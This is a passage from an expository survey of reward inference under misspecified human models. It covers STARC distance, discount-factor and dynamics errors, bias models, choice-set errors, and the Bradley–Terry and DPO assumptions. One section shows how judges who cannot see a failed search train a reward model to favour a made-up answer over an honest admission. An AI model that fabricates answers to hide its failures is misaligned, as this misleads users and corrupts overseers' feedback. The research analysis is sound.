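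The other tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Simulated players who misjudged their engines or were still learning to play produced the same pattern as in the gridworlds.

To include real biases, the researchers recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to copy their combined play. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the copied policy as the true human behaviour. Their assumed model followed this policy with some probability and a near-optimal policy the rest of the time. As that probability rose, the assumed model diverged less from the true behaviour, and the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

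This was an easy kind of improvement, because every step brought the model directly closer to the truth. A psychologist's model might instead get one bias right and leave another out. The learner also had to infer only one number in each test, and was given everything else about the reward.

### Comparing preferences by how they rank behaviour

Skalse and Abate object to measuring errors by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by 100 changes the numbers enormously but leaves her preferences the same. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for cycling are almost equal, yet they represent opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the rankings are identical exactly when three kinds of change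 can turn one function into the other:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ assigns any number to each situation. Whatever a person gains on arriving somewhere, she loses again on leaving, so the total does not depend on her route.
- Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's different outcomes but keeps the action's average reward the same.

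The STARC distance, which they use in their 2024 work, ignores all three. To calculate it, one takes all the versions of a reward function R that shaping and redistribution can produce and picks the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared values). Dividing this version by its length gives s(R), and the distance is

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

A distance of 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Any function that prefers some policies to others is 0.5 away from one that is indifferent between all of them. Skalse and Abate also put unrelated preferences at about 0.5, though the formula gives 0.71 for two functions at right angles. A small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that optimising one function instead of the other loses little, relative to the gap between the best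 and worst policies.

They use this distance to define robustness. Let f be the assumed rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and g the rule that people really follow. Then f is ε-robust to g if, for all reward functions,

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

In words, if a person wants R₂ but the learner can explain her behaviour by R₁, then R₁ and R₂ must be no more than ε apart. The full definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g can, and that the learner would get within ε of the truth if f were correct. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, we assume the learner already has the person's complete policy, so more observations can't help. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe this as the limit of infinite data.

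### Errors that do no harm

The 2023 work was stricter, requiring the inferred reward function to give exactly the same best policies as the true one, or exactly the same ranking of all policies. The table shows what Skalse and Abate could guarantee.

| Assumed model | Error in the model | Same best policies? | Same full ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Wrong temperature | Yes | Yes |
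| Boltzmann rationality | Other errors, if the best action is always the likeliest | Yes | No |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong weight on randomness | Yes | Yes |
| Optimality | Any | No | No |
| Any of the three | Wrong discount factor or dynamics | No | No |

If a person's temperature is the same in every situation, a learner that assumes the wrong temperature gets the scale of her preferences wrong but not their order. This is harmless unless someone has to weigh her preferences against another person's. For example, a commuter with a temperature of 0.25 who prefers cycling by 1 point cycles on 98% of days. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 infers a preference of 4 points, and makes all her other preferences four times too strong as well. If her temperature varies, for instance because her choices are noisier on rainy days, the learner can still identify her best policies but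 may get the rest of the ranking wrong.

The second row covers many kinds of imperfect decision-maker, but not the people in the earlier gamble if their extra weight on losses is a mistake. In that case, most of them decline when they should accept, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would get their best action wrong.

The optimality model assumes that every action a person takes is one of the best available, so a learner using it mistakes any slip for a preference. Even when people really are optimal, the learner can't recover their full ranking of policies, because many rankings share the same best policies.

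In the maximum causal entropy model, people value keeping their behaviour random as well as earning rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveller who takes a direct train even though a route with several changes is slightly faster. The direct train is safer for someone who might make a mistake and miss a connection.

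### What an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can hide

The last row of the table surprised Skalse and Abate, because engineers often choose a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023 they presumed that a nearly correct factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question for later work. Their 2024 results, which measure the size of the error, show that the ranking can be badly wrong even when the factor is nearly correct.

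Suppose a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 when the person's real factor is 0.96. The learner can't detect an added reward of

K(0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

for any number K, because this is potential shaping at a factor of 0.95. It leaves the predicted behaviour exactly the same. For the person, however, the same reward is

K(0.96Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) − 0.01KΦ(s′)

The first part is shaping at her own discount factor, which is harmless. The second part changes what she wants, and with K = 1,000 it equals −10Φ(s′).

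In a simple version with three situations, a commuter can go straight from home to work or stop at a cafe on the way. If Φ is 1 at the cafe and 0 elsewhere, the added reward is 950 points for entering the cafe and −1,000 for leaving it one step later.

| | At a factor of 0.95 | At a factor of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the cafe | +950 | +950 |
| Leaving it, discounted by one step | −950 | −960 |
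| Total | 0 | −10 |

If the stop is really worth about 5 points to her, this reward function makes it worth about −5 at her own discount factor. With K = −1,000, the stop would be worth about 15. The learner can't determine from her behaviour which of these is right.

This also explains the distance of 0.5. As K grows, the added term outweighs everything else in the reward function, so a large positive K and a large negative K give almost opposite preferences, with a STARC distance close to 1. Both fit the person's behaviour perfectly. Her true preferences can't be close to both, so at least one is about 0.5 or more away from them. Making the discount factor more accurate doesn't remove the problem. If the gap were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a K one hundred times larger would have the same effect.

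The damage depends on how someone uses the inferred reward function. With a discount factor of 0.95 and in the same environment, all of these functions give the same best actions, which are the ones the person chooses most often. If she is Boltzmann-rational, those are in fact her best actions. Problems arise when someone uses the function with a different discount factor, and even correcting 0.95 to the true 0.96 could lead to worse actions. In their long 2024 article, Skalse and Abate report a similar pattern even when the human model is right. The remaining ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the learner observed the person, but the inferred function is not guaranteed to work in a new one.

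Errors in the dynamics have the same effect. Suppose a learner believes a bus is on time 50% of the time, but the true figure is 51%. Adding 1,000 points for an on-time bus and subtracting 1,000 for a late one averages to zero at 50%, so the learner can't detect these changes. At 51%, they add 20 points to the value of taking the bus.

Skalse and Abate also describe a slippery grid on which a player who tries to go right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for any of these three moves, and another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal move. If each function gives the opposite rewards for the corresponding moves to the left, the two are equivalent on the slippery grid. On a grid without slipping, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

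### Why the two theories reach different conclusions

The theories differ partly in how they measure an error. Suppose two commuters both have a temperature of 1, but one prefers cycling by 0.01 points and the other prefers the bus by 0.01. The first cycles on 50.25% of days and the second on 49.75%, so a model error of half a percentage point is enough to confuse them. Mistaking one for the other is a tiny error in θ by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible.

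Skalse and Abate prove that for every continuous human model, including Boltzmann rationality, and any permitted error in the policy, however small, some pair of reward functions produces policies within that error of each other but is almost as far apart as possible. Requiring reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't help, because shaping can supply nearly all of the size without adding any real preference. But the commuter loses only 0.01 points a day if an assistant picks the wrong option for her. The STARC distance doesn't measure how much she cares, so this mistake counts the same as reversing a preference worth 1,000 points.

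They also make different assumptions about ambiguity. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and leave cases with several for future work. This assumption excludes the cafe example, where the functions with K = 1,000 and K = −1,000 fit equally well. Skalse and Abate object that such ties occur in most real problems. No ties could arise in the gridworld tests, where the learner could adjust only the value of the goal. A wrong discount factor could distort that value, but the learner could not add 950 points for entering a cafe.

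Finally, Hong and colleagues' bound averages over the data a person might produce and the situations she visits, while Skalse and Abate's definition covers the worst case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to violate it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner could fail their test and still come close to the truth for most reward functions. The failure may depend on a reward function that describes hardly anyone, such as one that gives a person 950 points for entering a cafe and takes away 1,000 for leaving.

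Hong and colleagues also qualify their optimism by pointing out that some environments would amplify even a small difference between the inferred and true rewards. They therefore give no bound on how well an AI system would serve a person in a new environment. Researchers usually infer a reward function, instead of copying the person's behaviour, because they want the system to work in new environments.

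### What restricting the possible rewards buys

Both theories suggest ruling out strange reward functions in advance. If no single step in the cafe example can be worth more than about 10 points, K can be no larger than about 10, and the hidden change shrinks from 10 points per visit to 0.1. Within such a limit, a smaller error in the discount factor does lead to a smaller error in the inferred preferences. Hong and colleagues' limits on divergence work in a similar way, since they are proportional to the largest possible reward.

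A tighter restriction can remove the problem altogether. Skalse and Abate give the example of reward functions that reward only a single step, such as reaching a destination. When the result of each action is certain, the best plan is to reach that step as soon as possible, whatever the discount factor, so assuming the wrong factor does no harm.

Restricting the reward functions can also turn a worst-case guarantee into one that holds with high probability. Suppose a set of simple reward functions has a 95% chance of containing the true one, and the learner always chooses from this set when a member fits the observed behavior. If the human model is ε-robust within the set, the inferred function is within ε of the truth with probability at least 95%.

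All of this depends on the true reward function being in the set, which is an assumption about what people want. If a player in the gridworld enjoyed exploring but the learner could adjust only the goal's value, the learner would have to explain her detours by changing that value.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a guarantee based on a different restriction. Their learner watches an expert in several environments and chooses where to watch next. The expert's behaviour doesn't have to match the assumed model at her true reward function, but it must match the model at a nearby one, and this nearby function must be the same in every environment. The loss from using the inferred function in those environments is then at most a constant multiple of

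(an error from limited data) + ε

where ε is the loss from the expert's own imperfect behaviour. The first part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but no number of demonstrations removes the second.

If the only error is in the temperature, then

ε ≤ (T/Tₑ − 1)² × M

where T is the assumed temperature, Tₑ is the expert's real one and M measures how strongly her behaviour responds to her rewards. A ratio that is off by 10% contributes at most 0.01M, and one that is off by 20% at most 0.04M. The loss is quadratic because policies close to the best one are almost as good as it is, so a small mistake costs very little. A wrong temperature costs something here, unlike in Skalse and Abate's ranking, because Villin and colleagues use the maximum causal entropy model and count the randomness of behaviour as part of its value. Getting the scale of the rewards wrong then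 produces behaviour that is too random or not random enough.

A new environment may cause a further loss if the best behaviour there depends on preferences that none of the observed environments revealed. The proof also defines "nearby" very strictly. With the settings from Villin and colleagues' experiments (100 steps and an inverse temperature of 20), the two reward functions can differ by only about 0.000005, when the true function has a length of up to 1. For a function of length 1, even a 1% error in the temperature would normally be far outside that range. The loss may still grow quadratically for larger errors, but the proof doesn't cover them.

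## Which wrong assumptions about people do the most damage?

Worst-case bounds are a poor guide to which mistakes matter in practice, because they describe the case where the error falls wherever it does the most harm. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares specific biases instead. It uses simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. Each bias changes one part of the calculation a rational person would use to value an action.

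| Bias | How the simulated person differs from a rational one |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Chooses better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | Misjudges how reliably actions have their likeliest result |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Feels losses and gains unequally, and each extra point less than the last |
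| Extremal | Judges a plan by its best moment instead of its total |
| Myopic discount | Uses too low a discount factor |
| Short horizon | Counts only the next few steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts short delays steeply and long ones gently |

### Why a biased person can reveal more than a rational one

The researchers built 20 small random environments and gave a learner 64 candidate reward functions. They scored the learner by its log loss, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the true reward function after watching someone. Before watching anyone, the learner gives each candidate a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16.

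The learner did well when it knew exactly which bias a person had and how strong it was. Seven of the eight biases, all except the prospect bias, had at least one strength at which 30 steps of behaviour revealed more than 30 steps from a perfectly rational person. Optimists were the most informative, followed by people with the opposite of an illusion of control, who acted as if every possible outcome were almost equally likely.

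Biased people can reveal more about their preferences than rational people, because a rational person often does the same thing whatever her preferences are. A rational commuter who prefers cycling will cycle every day, whether she prefers it by 1 point or by 10. A commuter whose choices are noisy, with a known temperature of 1, will cycle on 73% of days if she prefers it by 1 point and on practically every day if she prefers it by 10, so the frequency of her lapses shows how strongly she prefers cycling.

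The same thing happens with short-sighted players in one of Chan and colleagues' environments, a slippery five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewards. A player who falls into the hole loses 10 points. Suppose one reward is worth 4 points and the other, which is easier to reach, is worth either 1 or 0. A rational player takes the detour around the hole to the 4-point reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from her route what the other reward is worth. A player who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 point, but not if it is worth nothing.

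The effect also appeared in a driving simulation in which a car had to merge between two others. The driver had one of four possible preferences for speed, and the learner knew how far ahead the driver planned. The table shows the typical probability that the learner gave to the true preference, converted from the published log losses. The last column, from a separate inference method, shows how well a car drove when it followed the inferred reward function, with 1 as the best possible score.

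| Driver's planning horizon (steps) | Probability given to true preference | Score with inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.86 |

With four candidates, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever their preference. Those who planned fewer steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which made their preference easier to infer.

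### The cost of assuming Boltzmann rationality for everyone

In the grid, a player who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the 4-point reward, so she heads for the 1-point reward. A learner that wrongly assumes she is Boltzmann-rational treats her move as a choice between the two and infers that the smaller reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

A simplified version, in which each route's value is just the reward at its end, shows roughly how large the error is. At a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann-rational player would choose 1 point over 4 only 4.7% of the time, but would choose either of two equal rewards 50% of the time. One trip to the smaller reward therefore favours the false conclusion that the rewards are equal over the truth by about 10 to 1, and three trips favour it by almost 1,200 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1, which Chan and colleagues assumed in the random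 environments, a single trip would make the odds trillions to one.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality for every simulated person did damage much larger than any difference between the biases themselves. In some cases the learner would have done better to keep its initial guess, because observing the behaviour had made it confident of something false.

An approximately right model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that modelled a short horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse. These results support Hong and colleagues' view that better human models lead to better inferences, at least in small environments with few candidate rewards. But learning more from a biased person than from a rational one requires a precise model of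 her bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that her behaviour alone can't provide one.

### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options people considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice a cheaper packet in the same shop, which has dull packaging and more peanuts. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

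The error comes from the sum in the Boltzmann formula, which runs over the available options. If the flashy packet is the only one in the sum, the probability of buying it is 1 whatever she wants, so her purchase is no evidence about her preferences. Suppose the robot instead includes both packets in the sum and considers two possibilities, that she prefers the flashy packet by 2 points or that she prefers the dull one by the same amount. At a temperature of 1, she would buy the flashy packet 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. One purchase therefore favours the wrong answer by about 7 to 1, and three purchases favour it by about 400 to 1.

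Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error in four gridworlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those she considered. The learner assumed she had considered a different set of routes, and inferred from her demonstration how much she disliked lava and valued time. A robot then acted on those inferences. Regret is how many fewer points this robot scored than one whose learner knew the right set, so a negative value means that the error helped. Each row of the table covers 24 cases.

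| Who considers the best route | Learner's set compared with the person's | Average regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and learner | Leaves out some of her routes | 0.04 | – |
| Person and learner | Adds routes she did not consider | −0.04 | – |
| Person and learner | Does both | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| Learner only | Adds routes she did not consider | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Learner only | Does both | 2.06 | 24.7 |

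The median regret was zero in every row, because the robot usually chose an equally good route despite the error. The average in the last row is high because the robot chose a very bad route in a few cases.

In the first two rows, the person demonstrates the same best route whichever of the two sets she considers. Swapping her set with the learner's therefore turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, so the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. Leaving out routes still tends to make the learner overconfident, and adding them tends to make it underconfident.

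The most damaging errors happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the learner assumes she considered. In one example, the person considered two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed she had also considered several shorter routes with less lava. It therefore inferred that she wanted her route to be as long and have as much lava as possible, when she wanted the opposite.

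Similarly, the peanut shopper considered one packet, while the robot's set contained that packet and a better one. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes the harmless errors more likely. But the robot here assumed too large a set. Adding options worse than her choice gives some protection against the opposite inference, but adding better ones that she overlooked makes the inference worse.

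Real habits can cause such errors. In a fifth gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. She therefore demonstrated a long route through lava. The learner assumed she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, and the robot lost 0.67 points as a result. The learner gets no warning in such cases, because it can detect the mistake only if someone picks an option that its model rules out.

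### People who are still learning

Beginners often choose things they turn out not to want because they don't yet know what those things are like. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) gives the example of watching a friend try out slot machines. Her early choices depend on what she believes about the machines, not on how well they actually pay. The researchers therefore try to work out how much worse she thinks each machine is than the one she ends up playing most.

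In their method, the estimated gap for machine a is

z(best)σ(best) − z(a)σ(a)

Here "best" is the machine she plays most, z depends on how likely she is to choose a machine at that moment, and σ is how uncertain she is about its average payout. The observer can't see σ but can calculate it. If the payouts have a variance of 1, then after n plays

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + n)

where σ₀² is the variance of her prior, her belief before she started.

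In simulations of players with four machines over 2,000 rounds, the observer had the wrong prior for one machine, with σ₀² set to between a quarter of the right value and four times it. The errors in the inferred beliefs were largest early on and generally shrank as the player gained experience. They were worst when the wrong prior was for the best machine, because that machine appears in every comparison.

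The formula for σ explains the pattern. If the true σ₀² is 1 and the observer assumes 4, the calculated σ is twice what it should be before the first play. It is 26% too high after one play, 4% after ten and 0.4% after 100. The error shrinks as the player gains experience, not as the observer collects more data, so watching a thousand beginners make one choice each would not reduce it.

Early choices are also the most useful to observe, because once the player has settled on a machine, many different beliefs about the others lead to almost the same behaviour. A wrong prior therefore does its damage when there is most to learn. In other tests, a wrong rule for how beliefs turn into choices caused an error that lasted longer but stayed limited.

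Petriconi and colleagues used algorithms that explore efficiently as players, whereas people explore less predictably. In their test of wrong priors, the observer also knew the exact probability of every choice, but an observer normally sees only what people choose.

### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Developers of language models mostly learn rewards by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons between answers. This model is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a temperature of 1, so it can be wrong in similar ways to other models of how people decide. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that it assumes transitive preferences, which real preferences violate. Under this assumption, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C.

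The model is stricter than transitivity because the strengths of two preferences fix the strength of the third. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the reward difference in each pair is 1. The difference between A and C must then be 2, so people should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 75% of the time, no set of rewards can match all three figures.

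*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the data instead of assuming that the model is right. It shows that if the preferred and rejected answers are statistically independent, the fitted reward is the logarithm of a ratio, which is how common an answer is among the preferred answers divided by how common it is among the rejected ones. Anything that makes an answer win more often raises this ratio, whether or not it makes the answer better. For example, Raheja and Pochhi report that annotators favour longer answers even when the quality is the same. A reward model fitted to those annotators' choices will give longer answers higher rewards, as if people wanted length.

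### When different people want different things

Reward models usually combine the judgments of many people. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the fitted rewards then rank answers by their Borda count. The Borda voting rule scores each option by how often it beats the others.

Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Everyone applies their ranking without error, and each pair of answers comes up equally often.

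| Answer | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.00 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. More data from the same people would not change this.

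The reason lies in how maximum likelihood works. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rates for each answer must add up to the same total as its real ones:

Σ P(i over j) = Σ (real win rate of i over j)

Both sums run over all the other answers j. The right-hand side is the Borda count of answer i. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher rewards, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

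B may well be the better choice, since it is nobody's least favourite, while A is the least favourite of 40 people. But the result depends on C, which almost nobody would choose. Without C in the data, A would win by 60 to 40 and get the higher reward. A developer can therefore change which good answer the AI system learns to produce by adding a poor one to the comparisons.

Combining people's choices also hides how much they care. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes how each person chooses, and 60% of people are 3 points better off with A while 40% are 30 points better off with B. A wins 57% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A 0.29 points ahead, even though people are on average 10.2 points better off with B.

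The data don't reveal these groups either, because a population in which everyone slightly prefers A would produce the same 57%. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying hidden groups with different preferences requires rankings of three or more answers, not just comparisons between two.

### When preferences form a cycle

Dong and colleagues give an example with three answers where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. To match these win rates, the reward difference in each pair would have to be log 2, or 0.69, which adds up to 2.08 around the cycle. But reward differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The closest fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by 17 percentage points.

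Such a cycle can appear even when each person's preferences are consistent, for example if a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Voting theorists have known about this problem, called Condorcet's paradox, since the eighteenth century. Individuals can have cyclic preferences too. Raheja and Pochhi explain that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons, as when someone chooses between two answers on accuracy and between another two on tone.

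The damage depends on which differences between answers the reward model can detect. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers, its representation, and calculates the reward from those. If A and C have the same representation, the model must give them the same reward and predict 50%, although people prefer C two thirds of the time. A richer representation can tell them apart, but the model must then fit the cycle, which no single reward can do. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's excess error is the sum of two parts, the information lost in the representation and the disagreement that no single reward can fit. The second part is at least a constant times a weighted average of the squared totals around cycles of three.

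They measured both parts of the error on simulated data and on three real datasets of preferences for jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the representation became richer, the error from lost information fell and the error from disagreement rose. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate size. The increase beyond that size probably comes from limited data or imperfect training rather than from the richer representation itself, because with unlimited data, a flexible reward model could ignore the additional detail and do no worse than before.

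The problem remains even without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on the comparisons, but it still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, and Dong and colleagues extend their result to DPO. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also studies how DPO is limited when no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences. It distinguishes this from the case where such scores exist but the language model isn't flexible enough to represent them.

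### When the judge sees only part of what happened

People may also compare answers without knowing how an AI system produced them, in which case their choices depend on what they believe happened. Suppose an assistant searches for a fact and fails to find it. Admitting this is worth 2 points to the user. A made-up answer is worth 10 points if it is correct and −10 if it is false. A person judging the two responses can't see the failed search and thinks the made-up answer has a 90% chance of being correct. They therefore value it at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points, which is more than the 2 points for admitting the failure.

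A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers the made-up answer 99.8% of the time. The reward model learns to score the made-up answer 6 points higher than the honest answer, when it should score it 12 points lower. Training then rewards the assistant for hiding its failures.

This is the same mistake as in Steinhardt and Evans's closed cafe example. Unlike the previous two problems, it would remain even if all the judges had identical, perfectly consistent preferences. The Bradley–Terry model could then fit their choices exactly, so a good fit would not rule out the mistake.

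### Does any departure from the model multiply the data needed?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, makes a much stronger claim about the Bradley–Terry model. According to its abstract, the number of comparisons needed jumps as soon as people depart from the assumed preference model at all.

The theorem behind the claim covers a narrow setting. A learner must rank n items, each with a separate score, from comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. The smallest gap between two scores is Δ. The largest difference between a real choice probability and the model's prediction is γ, and an adversary decides where these differences occur. When γ is zero, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to n log n/Δ². According to the theorem, that number grows at least in proportion to n²/γ² for any γ above zero.

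This can't be true of very small departures. In one of Guo's simulations, 1,847 comparisons were enough to rank 100 items when people followed the model exactly. If each choice probability changed by at most one in a million, the chance of any of those answers changing would be less than 0.2%, so the same method would almost always give the same ranking. Yet n²/γ² would be 10 quadrillion.

The proof doesn't establish the formula. The full version, in an appendix, shows that the learner needs at least log n/(4γ²) comparisons, then treats this as equivalent to n²/γ² without a valid step between them. For 100 items and a γ of 0.01, the first expression is about 11,500 and the second is 100 million. A shorter version in the main text uses different inequalities, which give a minimum proportional to n²γ²/Δ², and this shrinks to zero as the departure does. The appendix also places the jump at γ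 = Δ/n instead of at zero, which contradicts the claim about "any" departure.

In Guo's simulations, a γ of 0.01 raised the number of comparisons from 1,847 to 15,329 for 100 items and from 19,412 to 387,241 for 500 items. With that γ, 500 items took about 25 times as many comparisons as 100 items, which is consistent with growth in proportion to n². Departures of this size may therefore greatly increase the number of comparisons needed in the worst case, although the theorem remains unproved.

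Sometimes no number of comparisons between two items would reveal which has the higher score. If their scores differ by 0.008, the better one should win 50.2% of the time, but a departure of one percentage point from that rate could make it lose more often than it wins.

Guo also simulated the effect on the final system. With no departure from the assumed model of choice, DPO and training with a separate reward model both achieved an expected reward of about 0.94. With a γ of 0.2, the reward fell to 0.73 for DPO, 0.84 for training with a large reward model, and 0.75 for training with a small one. Guo explains the large reward model's advantage by assuming that some setting of its parameters is almost correct. That doesn't guarantee that training will find this setting, since both methods fit the same comparisons with the same formula.

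It isn't clear how large γ is for real people. Guo estimates it at 0.06 to 0.14 from how often annotators disagree, but annotators can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. If everyone has a 73% chance of preferring A to B, two annotators will disagree 39% of the time. The counts of comparisons also don't carry over directly to language models, because their reward models score answers by shared features. One comparison can then inform the scores of many answers, and a systematic departure from Bradley–Terry can distort all of them.

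## Can preferences be learned without trusting the human model?

If any fixed assumption about how people decide is likely to be wrong somewhere, one alternative is to learn the human model from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tries this. It describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner with an accurate model of how she plans could tell whether she underestimated the work and had wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and had wanted to finish even later, but a learner that attributes all her errors to noise can't.

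### Learning how people plan

Behaviour alone can't separate a person's planner from her reward function, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. In one version of their method, they also knew what the person wanted in some of those tasks. In the other, they knew none of the rewards but assumed that the person plans almost optimally.

A neural network stands in for the planner. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. With some known rewards, the method has two steps:

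1. Give the network the maps and the known rewards, and adjust its weights until its policies match the person's.
2. Fix the weights. For each new task, start with a guess at the reward function and adjust the guess until the network's policy matches what the person did.

When the rewards were unknown, the researchers first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents. They then adjusted its weights and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

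They tested both versions on simulated people in random 14-by-14 mazes with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One planned optimally, one was short-sighted, two discounted the future hyperbolically, one was overconfident that moves would go as planned, and one was underconfident. Each also had a noisy counterpart. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned by following the inferred rewards, averaged from the published results.

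| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network learns the planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network learns the planner, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |

Learning the planner was safer than committing to either assumption. But for people who act without noise, it did no better than assuming optimality with the same network, and both were 9 points behind the exact planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. Their network updates the value of each square from its neighbours ten times, so information about a reward spreads only about ten squares, and some routes are longer than that. The second step searches for rewards that make this flawed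 planner reproduce the behaviour, so the planner's flaws carry into the rewards.

Their conclusion seems too harsh for noisy people, since the exact planner did much worse than the learned planners in that case. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise would probably have done better, but they didn't test one.

The assumption of near-optimal planning was essential when no rewards were known. Without the initial training on optimal agents, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet when the person was optimal, this version predicted 72% of her moves in new mazes, more than any other method. The exact planner earned 98% of the reward but predicted only 26% of the moves. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers every method's accuracy. Even so, choosing the method with the most accurate predictions would have meant choosing the one with nearly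 useless inferred rewards.

Shah and colleagues suggested a middle ground between learning everything and assuming a specific bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) takes this approach by estimating people's biases with a structured model of attention. It draws on research suggesting that people plan with simplified pictures of the world because their attention is limited. Such a structure leaves less to learn, but the model can still be misspecified if people's mistakes have other causes.

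### Tasks where the reward is known

*Supervised Reward Inference* achieved a larger improvement on Shah and colleagues' mazes by dropping the planner. It trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards are known. With about 5,000 examples of policies and their rewards, it came close to the maximum score for every kind of simulated person.

The main version of the method has two parts. One network, f, compresses a few recordings of behaviour, τ, into a short list of numbers. The other, g, uses that list to predict the reward R(s) of any situation s. Training minimises

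E[(g(s, f(τ)) − R(s))²]

The best prediction under squared error is the average reward of s across all the tasks in which people behaved this way. Total reward is a sum, so the policy that does best under these average rewards also has the highest expected total reward, given the behaviour. The method therefore makes the best possible use of the behaviour if it has unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and training that finds the best fit, and if behaviour on new tasks comes from the same distribution as behaviour on the labelled ones.

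This guarantee doesn't mean the method finds out what a particular person wants. In the running example, the $110/$100 gamble is worth −$5 to people who really dislike losses more and +$5 to people who overweight them by mistake, and both groups make the same choices. If 70% of the people in the labelled data belong to the first group, the gamble's average value is −$2 and the system advises everyone to decline. That is the best advice it can give to people like those in the data. But if only 30% of its users belong to the first group, the correct average is +$2, and the system can't detect the difference from their choices.

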